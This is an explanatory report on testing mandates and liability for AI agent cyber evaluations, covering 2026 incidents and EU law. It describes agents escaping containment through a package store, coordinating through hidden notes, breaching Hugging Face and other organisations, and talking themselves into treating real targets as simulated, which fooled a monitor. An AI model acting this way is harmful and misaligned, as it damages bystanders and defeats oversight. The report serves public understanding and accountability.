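# Should safety tests on AI agents be required by law, and who is responsible when they are run carelessly?

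## What are these tests, and who takes part in them?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. While a chatbot answers a question and waits, an agent built on the same model can open a file, run a program, read the error message, try something else and continue for hours with little or no human oversight. The companies that train these models, called developers here, test them before release. In some tests, they ask an agent to do something harmful, such as break into a computer network, in an environment they intend to keep isolated. In 2026, several of these tests reached the real systems of organisations that had no part in them. Whether the law should require developers to run such tests, and who is responsible when someone runs one carelessly, depend a good deal on how the tests work.

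### Evaluations, red teams and audits

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including harmful things, whether or not it would do them in normal use. In a red-team test, people or software act as attackers to find weaknesses or dangerous behaviour; the EU's AI Act calls this adversarial testing. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, standardised evaluations give every model the same tasks, so testers can compare the results. Red teams adapt their attacks to each system, which lets them find unexpected failures. However, researchers doubt that different teams would get the same results, and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

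Red-team tests and capability evaluations are easy to confuse in cybersecurity, because the agent itself plays the attacker. When a red team tests a chatbot, the chatbot is usually the target. In a cyber capability evaluation, the model attacks a made-up network, so a mistake in the set-up can expose a stranger's computer to attack. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, treats red-team tests and evaluations of agents as separate subjects and leaves both out of scope. It leaves out agents because they raise extra questions, such as how to configure the sandbox, the restrictions that keep an agent from affecting the outside world.

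An audit is different from a test. Auditors review whether an organisation or system conforms to a standard, policy or procedure, and they can often do so from documents without running the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that from January 2028, outside auditors in Illinois will check whether AI companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether the plans are any good. A company whose plan called for very little testing could pass, so "testing mandate" here means a legal duty to carry out a test, not a duty to publish, report or submit to an audit.

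### A cyber evaluation from start to finish

A test begins with a threat that somebody takes seriously. Irregular, a security company, tests unreleased models for leading developers, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes in some detail how it builds an evaluation. In one case, its staff and a partner had identified the danger that a malicious employee at a medium-sized company would use an AI model to get at sensitive data in a production database, the live one the business runs on. Irregular turned this into a series of stages in which the agent had to survey the company's systems, find and use private keys, gather information about the target, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

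Earlier evaluations were simpler. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. In such a challenge, testers hide secret information, the flag, on another machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also started with public challenges like these. It then moved to building its own because, according to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the public ones were unrealistic and not very complex, and they poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders do.

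The agent works in a test environment, a set of computers and a network that testers intend to cut off from systems outside the test. For an elaborate scenario, they build a cyber range, a simulated network that mimics an organisation's real one. Irregular's engineers invent a company, normally check that no existing company or website uses the name, and place the target at internal addresses on their own network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI runs its agents inside virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, to keep them away from the rest of its infrastructure. Even a closed environment tends to contain other companies' products. OpenAI (2026) gave the models in its ExploitGym evaluation no direct internet access, but their isolation still depended partly on Artifactory, a commercial product for storing and distributing software packages.

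The testers then write the instructions, which set the objective. In Irregular's insider scenario, the instructions also gave the target's name and the internal addresses where the agent should find it. Anthropic's capture-the-flag prompts deliberately prescribe no method, because an agent that follows prescribed steps shows only that it can follow them. The instructions that matter most to bystanders cover which systems are in scope and whether the agent has internet access. Anthropic now counts a clear statement of scope among the simple fixes available to testers.

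One attempt at the task is called a run. A single run proves little, because the same agent may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. An agent also tends to do better with a larger budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI concluded that accurate estimates of cyber ability probably need much larger budgets than testers commonly assume. On its ranges, AISI allowed Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at the limit. Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more on the new model and at least one older model for comparison. It usually has about 48 to 72 hours to do this, so the runs go too fast for anyone to read along.

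Scoring is the easy part, because the agent either produces the flag or does not. Testers report the share of runs that succeeded, and on a long range they can also count the stages that the agent completed. AISI reports some results as a time horizon, which here means the length of task that a model completes with 80 per cent reliability on a token budget capped at 2.5 million. Without the cap, the latest models it tested succeeded so often on its narrow task set that it could not calculate a horizon. One response is to make the tests harder. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a paper from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, presents an open collection of ranges on which agents must exploit real web vulnerabilities, move through enterprise-like networks and alter their attack code to get past defences. Leading systems already complete what the lab calls "a non-trivial fraction" of the tasks.

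Testers cannot tell from the score alone, however, where else the agent went. For that they need the logs, which Irregular acknowledges are hard to read. The agent's job is to attack things, so even a log of proper behaviour looks criminal, and ordinary monitoring software flags nearly all of it. To distinguish an attack on the simulated target from an attack on somebody else, the reviewer has to know how that particular evaluation was supposed to work. The evidence may also appear hundreds of turns into a run. Irregular considers manual review necessary but insufficient. Timing matters as much as thoroughness, because a reviewer who reads the log a week later can only notify the victim of an attack that live monitoring could have stopped. AISI is now introducing live monitoring.

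After testing, the developer decides whether to release the model and with what protections. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when making these decisions, and that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The results are imperfect evidence. AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had gained access to them, but said its test ranges are easier targets than real networks because they lack some security features. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and if a model behaves differently under test, its developer may draw the wrong conclusion.

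### Why testers weaken safeguards and open the network

Testers often run these evaluations with reduced safeguards, meaning that they weaken a model's usual refusals or filters to measure its full ability. A developer can switch off only the classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block misuse, and leave the model's own safety training in place. It can go further and use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks that training as well. AISI, as a trusted partner, can disable developers' cyber classifiers for its tests.

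Testers have good reason to remove a model's safeguards. If the model refuses to attack a server, the tester learns that the refusal works, but not what the model could do for someone who got around it. Developers need to know that to decide how strong the safeguards must be. But the same safeguards would otherwise stop the agent from attacking a stranger's computer during the test. Anthropic accepts this, and writes that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

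Internet access is more contested. Irregular argues that it is "at times critical" because real attackers use the internet, so a scenario without it doesn't measure the full threat. AISI allowed it for the same reason, and so that agents could download tools. Yet Anthropic reports that most of the public benchmarks it uses run without a connection, and AISI already applied fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The need for realism therefore supports access for some tests, and even for those it supports limited access, such as to a list of download sites, more strongly than unrestricted access. AISI has since moved close to this view, and will now treat internet access as a choice that somebody must justify.

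Each choice makes the other more dangerous. An open connection makes an agent more likely to reach a bystander (a person or organisation that took no part in the test but whose systems the test affected), and missing safeguards make the agent more likely to attack once it gets there. Anthropic also points out that ranges commonly include lifelike details, so a lifelike target is not a clear sign to the model that it has left the exercise.

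Conventional security testing deals with this through consent. In a penetration test, authorised experts attack a network to find its weaknesses before an intruder does. In an opinion piece for the Indian news outlet DT Next, Blanchette writes that the profession requires authorisation and a defined scope before testing begins, and that permission to test one's own network does not extend to anyone else's. He adds that human testers recognise when to stop, while an agent may treat the boundary as another obstacle. A developer can authorise an attack on a company it has invented, but an attack on a real company needs that company's consent.

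### Who decides what

Six kinds of party appear in the legal argument, and their control over a test is very unequal.

| Party | Role | Decisions it usually controls |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | Whether to test, which version to test, which safeguards to switch off, whether to release |
| Outside tester | A firm or institute, separate from the developer, that designs or runs the test | Scenario, target names, construction of the environment, network settings |
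| Supplier of infrastructure | Provides the software, machines or connections that the test uses | Security and repair of its own products |
| Bystander | Took no part in the test | Its own defences only |
| Regulator | Enforces duties that a legislature has created | Demands for information, rules and penalties, so far as the statute allows |
| Government institute | Studies and tests models for the state | The settings of its own tests, and what it publishes about them |

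In practice, the work of running a test can be split between companies. In the evaluations that Anthropic ran with Irregular, Anthropic supplied the prompt and Irregular the environment, so to write a truthful prompt, Anthropic needed to know how Irregular had configured its machines. Irregular now plans a clearer process for recording each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers. Either company or both can review the logs. A government institute that runs a test makes the same kinds of decisions as any other outside tester, and should not be mistaken for a regulator.

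### Three separate duties

A legislature can separately impose a duty to test, a duty to test safely and a duty to pay for harm, though much of the public debate merges them. Suppose that an agent escapes its test environment and copies patient records from a clinic. The developer has not broken a duty to test, because it was testing, but it may well have broken a duty to test safely if it left open a connection that nobody had checked. Whether it must pay the clinic depends on the liability rule. A developer that runs no tests harms no clinic in this way, and a duty to test would apply to it but a duty to test safely would not.

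Negligence is civil liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability is civil liability for harm even if the person who caused it took reasonable care, so the clinic would not need to prove that anyone was careless. A safe harbour is a rule that protects a tester from legal action if the tester meets stated conditions. Criminal law applies separately from all of these. In the United States, the main federal statute against computer intrusion is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

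Judging whether a test was run negligently requires a standard of reasonable care, which is hard to define in so young a field. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST, the US standards agency, sought comments until the end of March 2026 on draft practices for automated tests of language models. The practices are voluntary, and the agency wrote that consistent ones "are only beginning to emerge." They focus on whether test results are valid and reproducible, but a clinic's lawyer would want to know what a competent tester does to keep the agent inside the test environment.

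## What went wrong when tests reached real systems in 2026?

AI agents under test reached real systems in two different ways in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In a separate group of cases, agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attacked real organisations during tests run by an outside tester, Irregular. Its prompts told the agents that they had no internet connection, but the connection was live, so they didn't have to break out of anything. This difference matters when deciding who was careless.

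### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI designed and ran this test itself. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it later said it had never meant to release. Both were attempting ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had turned off its cyber classifiers. The weak point was Artifactory, a package store that could reach the outside world even though the agents' isolation partly depended on it.

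Agents had been probing that store for two months. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, an agent in a training run on 8 May received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later another agent, short of a different file, left a note in the store asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May agents had used it to get online, and around then an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden connections.

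On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call team advised that the run could continue. The agents then used the store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. After a second alert the next day, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. It resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same product.

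Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they used login credentials left exposed on the public web and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to compromise parts of its production infrastructure and download four private code repositories. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that they reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

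Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July. It learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's reconstruction from a talk OpenAI gave in August (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI told Hugging Face where the attack had come from on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

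It is hard to call OpenAI careless for failing to fix a flaw that nobody knew about, but easier to fault it for letting the June run continue and for restarting on 7 July with the same product as the main way out of the environment. By then OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken control of that product once. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It also says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp in early July that the agents were communicating on this scale. That explains the mistake, but it also means that information one team had in May did not reach the people who needed it.

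OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' conduct. Two staff members at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It describes agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days. Anthropic found no such coordination in its own cases, where each run involved a single agent.

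### The open connection in Irregular's environments

The Irregular cases came to light because of Hugging Face. On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber evaluations for runs in which its model, Claude, might have reached the internet. It examined 141,006 runs and by the next day had found three incidents across six of them.

Four of those six runs affected the same company. Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real internet domain, and when Claude Opus 4.7 could not capture the flag on the simulated target, it attacked the real company instead, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's longer assessment, published in September, adds that the model deleted a user account. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most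 Python software is installed. Fifteen systems ran the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the remaining run, an unnamed research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours while the model was still working, so the model searched more widely and broke into an unrelated organisation's systems.

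A fourth incident emerged in August. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic staff found a set of transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, that the company's first search had missed. In one, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. The search found no other case as serious, which left the total at four incidents in seven runs.

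The other developers disclosed less. OpenAI (2026) said that Irregular had told it on 29 July about a test in which a model attacked a real website, again because the fictional target's name matched a real domain. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed that Irregular was involved in an incident of Meta's own. Google was the last to disclose, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), although Irregular says it informed the developers concerned in late July.

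| Developer | When the public learned | What the developer reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July; fourth incident in September | Four incidents in seven runs |
| OpenAI | 4 August | An attack on a real website |
| Meta | Early August | An attack on one outside service |
| Google | 18 September | Break-ins at three companies' systems in May |

It is still not quite clear how the connection came to be open. Anthropic's July post blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies, but also describes a misconfiguration that neither knew about. OpenAI mentions only a misconfiguration. Irregular writes that internet access was "unintentionally made available", although it also defends controlled access in some tests. A misconfiguration and a misunderstanding are different mistakes. If an engineer left the connection open by accident, the failure was mainly in building and checking the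 environment. If Irregular meant some environments to have access and Anthropic wrote prompts assuming they had none, the failure was in communication between the companies, and either could have caught it by asking.

The two kinds of failure also differ in who controlled the test and who noticed the damage.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | Irregular cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the environment? | OpenAI, with JFrog's product inside it | Irregular; Anthropic wrote the prompts for its own runs |
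| Who decided on safeguards? | OpenAI | Anthropic for its own models; OpenAI's models also ran with reduced safeguards |
| Who decided on network access? | OpenAI, which allowed package downloads but no direct connection | Irregular configured the environment; it and Anthropic say the open access was unintended |
| Who was watching? | OpenAI's monitoring tools and on-call staff, who saw alerts in June and July | Neither Irregular nor Anthropic caught the intrusions as they happened |
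| Who detected the intrusion? | Hugging Face, on its own systems | Anthropic, in a later review of its runs |
| When did the bystander learn the source? | 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended | From 27 July for Anthropic's first three incidents, the earliest of which dated to April; after August's discovery for the January incident |

The delays in the right-hand column are more troubling. Hugging Face's security team caught the attack. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and in late July it was still trying to reach the third. The organisations might never have known if Anthropic had not gone back through its records. Anthropic concedes that either company could have prevented the incidents, or at least made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs live and reviewing them more thoroughly.

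### One incident or many?

Irregular's post says that every disclosure after Anthropic's concerned "the same underlying issue", which began in a single evaluation scenario, and that the incidents are not materially separate. Constantin largely agrees that the underlying issue was the same. She argues that one misconfigured environment is a problem with managing a supplier, and that the incidents would have been about what models can do if four developers had lost control of four models.

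However, the claim about a single scenario does not fit Anthropic's account. Anthropic wrote in July that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and its September assessment places the fourth in another challenge. Irregular's description fits the problem of the matching company name, which is the focus of its post and which it says affected "a few" customers. The description does not cover the package on PyPI or the research model's attack on unrelated systems. All of these cases involved an open connection.

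Even if that counts as one fault, it lasted for months. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, but Anthropic's ran from January into at least April. The early version of Opus 4.6 got out in January by the same route that the research model found months later. Leaving one hole open for that long is not obviously less careless than leaving several open briefly.

When Martin asked Irregular whether other clients had been affected, a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to go into detail. The spokesperson also said there were "no current open issues" but would not say whether "issues" meant faults in the set-up or attacks not yet disclosed. If Irregular told all the developers in late July, as it says, it already knew about Google. Its August post said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" (further down, it mentions only "some of the relevant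 parties"), but Google did not confirm its case until mid-September. Readers in August therefore had good reason to think the list was complete. Although a duty of confidence to a client could explain the silence, it is fair to call Irregular's account evasive about which clients were affected.

Martin also contrasts Irregular's statement that the incidents involved no "sophisticated cyber action" with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 went. Irregular has a better case here, because Anthropic also says that its models used basic techniques. Mythos 5 was persistent rather than sophisticated, though the owner of a compromised system may not care much about the difference.

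Adding up the developers' figures would not give the number of victims. Irregular says that several models attacked the same domain, so one company may appear in more than one developer's total. Anthropic found a hint of this in its transcripts. When Opus 4.7 got inside the company's system, it found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Conversely, the single PyPI run reached 15 systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them.

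Irregular puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but does not give the number of simulations or incidents behind the figure. Anthropic's July count works out at about 1 in 23,500 of the runs in which it thought Claude could have got online, so the two rates do not measure the same thing. Dividing seven by 481 million would not give a useful rate either, because the wider search included a great deal of material unrelated to hacking.

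Even a low rate of intrusions per run is a concern, because Irregular runs thousands of simulations in two or three days before a release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester that ran 5,000 simulations on each model would expect one intrusion for every two models. The intrusions would probably cluster because every repetition of a faulty scenario repeats the fault, as happened when four runs hit the same company.

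*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 26 September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) describes these as cases in which models got past monitors and guardrails during internal safety testing, and cites Axios as saying that most are not known to have caused tangible harm. The incidents may be evidence of how often agents misbehave, but they do not belong in a count of bystanders.

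### Careless set-up or model behaviour?

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." A harness is the software that runs an agent and gives it tools. In an alignment failure, the model itself acts against what people intend. There was a reasonable argument for Anthropic's view, since the model had been told to attack something and that the internet was out of reach, but not which systems were off limits. Irregular went further and wrote that the case of the matching name revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's behaviour, since the real site was poorly defended and most leading models would have found it easy to exploit.

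In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote in its reasoning, where the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The company now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

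Much of the evidence comes from resampling. Anthropic's researchers returned to a chosen point in a transcript, changed what the model could see, and let it continue from there many times. If the model attacked because it genuinely believed the target wasn't real, clear signs that the target was real should have made it stop.

In all four original runs, Opus 4.7 identified the company's system as real, but it never stopped for that reason. In the reruns it acted against the company about 69 per cent of the time, though mostly by only reading pages or data. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old barely changed the figure, to about 67 per cent. A notice from the site forbidding access reduced it to about 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Permission seems to have affected the model's behaviour, but the model hardly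 ever checked whether it had any. When asked outright, it usually claimed to be authorised, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it conceded in every case that it was not authorised.

Mythos 5 is the more worrying case. Early in its run it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. Separate copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems, but during the run it clearly recognised this only about 1 per cent of the time. In reruns of the point where it committed to the upload, stronger hints made it far more likely to write that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route,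 and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of reruns.

Timing also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the researchers reminded it which systems were in scope immediately before it acted, but only 40 per cent of the time when they gave the reminder three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs the instruction. It reported the same pattern in October after studying the UK AI Security Institute's own test incident. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 abandoned an attack already under way in 2 per cent of reruns, and in only 5 per cent when it saw explicit evidence of real victims. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that internet access in the institute's test was deliberate.

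The research model did end its attack after it recognised the name of a real company and declared it out of scope. In July, Anthropic took this as a cautiously hopeful sign that newer models behave better. The reruns weakened that hope, because from the same point the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it stopped every time. The model could therefore respond properly once its reasoning treated the target as real, but testers could not rely on it to reach that conclusion unaided.

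Two of the incidents also show that agents badly need a way to abandon a task. When the researchers told the research model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command failed because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured. The agent then looked elsewhere and broke into a stranger's machine. Its failure to question whether it was allowed to do that is a problem with the model, but Anthropic was responsible for the broken command.

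These experiments have limits. Most of the reruns begin partway through a transcript in which the model is already misbehaving, another model simulates some of the responses, and AI graders classify much of the output. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, although the September findings are less flattering to it than the July ones. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. The evidence that the models discounted signs that the situation was real is fairly strong, but the evidence about what they "believed" is weak, as Anthropic acknowledges.

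In the Hugging Face case, the agents' behaviour is even harder to leave out of the explanation. They attacked the software that kept them in, shared what they learned and went after another company's servers for help with a test, rather than simply getting out through an open connection. But the settings mattered too. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI's automated review system would also have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but it was not running during the test.

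Anthropic's tests of its own defences support the same conclusion, with one exception. The classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

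The two explanations are therefore compatible. Anthropic still believes that isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents. A model that stopped at the first clear sign of a real target would also have prevented much of the harm, but nobody can yet check a model's restraint as confidently as a tester can check the network, which the tester controls, before a run begins. The developers, at least, had some reason to know that it was risky to rely on an agent's good judgement to make up for an unchecked connection. Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, and OpenAI had watched agents attack Artifactory weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

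METR will partly have to judge what Anthropic foresaw and whether it has correctly separated the model's role from that of the set-up. Anthropic and METR signed an agreement for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to employees whom Anthropic has allowed to share confidential information. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report covers Anthropic's use of AI in its research and is separate from the investigation. METR does not appear to have published findings from the investigation by that date.

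## Does any law require developers to run these tests?

European Union law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial tests. The United States has no such law. California, New York and Illinois instead require developers to publish safety plans and report to the state, and Illinois will also require audits. No rule in either place requires a developer to connect an agent to the live internet during a test.

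### Two claims about compulsion

In the debate about the 2026 incidents, some people claim that nobody compels developers to run risky evaluations, while others claim that the law already requires some of these evaluations.

Testing is broadly voluntary in the United States, and people usually assume this rather than say so outright. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, the US congressman Greg Casar complained of "no real regulations" and called for mandatory independent testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion lists mandatory testing before release among the features of a better system. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that AI companies now in effect "grade their own homework". Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing*,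 a vendor's blog post, treats slowing down as the companies' own decision and Chinese competition as the obstacle.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 that Article 55(1) of the EU's AI Act requires model evaluations. *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, argues that under the Act, caution such as Anthropic's decision to restrict access to its Mythos model is "not simply a matter of corporate responsibility". That argument concerns who may use a model and does little to show that anyone must test it.

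Both claims can be true, because a law can require an evaluation without requiring a risky one. Whether EU law does so depends on its wording.

### What Article 55 demands

The AI Act uses the word "provider" for a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. Article 55(1)(a) places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate their models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows the Act, gives the full text on its page *Article 55*. Testing is therefore mandatory for these providers, and one that only published a safety plan would break the Act.

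A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider whose model exceeds this threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

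The threshold may soon cover far more than the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. Their statement, which appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise it or add other criteria. Otherwise, developers could have to run frontier tests on fairly ordinary models.

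Article 55 does not mention cyberattacks, weakened safeguards, internet access or outside testers. Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate, so a provider could in principle do all the testing itself. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Article 55's reference to standardised protocols is also awkward because, as NIST acknowledged, consistent practices have hardly begun to emerge.

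### When the duty begins, and what counts as research

The duty has applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its powers to enforce the duty in August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A developer that released a powerful model in the EU in early 2026 without evaluating it had therefore broken the law, although the Commission could not yet act. Some news coverage confused these dates. For example, the Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* described the obligations as new in August 2026.

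Recital 114 calls for the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" (reprinted beside Article 55 in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The sensible reading is that a provider must have tested the model by the day of release and keep its assessment up to date afterwards.

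But Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its release. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 further exempts some purely internal uses, if they are not essential to a product sold to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that never releases a model in the EU may therefore not have to evaluate it at all, however dangerous it is.

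The EU AI Act requires a provider to have tested its model before release but, read literally, does not regulate how the provider conducts the test. If an agent breaks into a stranger's computer during that test, the provider could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to collect data and check that the system meets the rules. This definition makes it hard to argue that an agent is being tested in real-world conditions just because it is on the live internet. A cyber evaluation that accidentally leaves its simulated network fits the definition poorly. An evaluation in which the tester deliberately gave the agent internet access may fit better, but attacking an uninvolved third party would still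 not be the system's intended purpose.

Other arguments for applying the Act are stronger. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", and recital 115 refers to serious incidents that development causes. Testers also often evaluate a version of a model that is already on sale. The glossary of the Code of Practice generally treats a version with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so a developer that switched off the safeguards on a released model could not easily call the result a new research prototype.

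In the Hugging Face case, one of OpenAI's models was a prototype not meant for release, so the argument for the research exclusion is strongest there. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cases raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a test. The legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the July attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The question remains open, and the Commission would do well to answer it in guidance so that developers do not have to guess.

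### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in much of what Article 55 leaves out. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its Safety and Security chapter for the Commission. Companies choose whether to sign the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

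Signatories to the Code must consider four specified risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must run evaluations that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour. They can choose the method, such as question sets, benchmarks, red teams or simulations, as long as it suits the model and the risk.

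Signatories must carry out the full process at least before putting the model on the market. During development and afterwards, they also run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set themselves, such as a given amount of training or a new tool. These evaluations can be automated and need not meet the Code's detailed standards. A signatory must repeat the full process if something later undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near misses, so a signatory whose model breaks out of one test may well have to run more.

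Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art "elicitation", meaning technical work to bring out everything a model can do. A developer might give the model more computing time, better tools, further training or more careful instructions. The developer must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve. Typing a few questions into the public chatbot isn't enough if a plausible attacker is a criminal group that can remove the model's refusals and build its own attack software.

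The Code also applies this standard to the model's attempts to deceive its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. The evaluation must match how customers will use the model, including the tools they will give it. The standard becomes harder to meet as attackers become more skilled.

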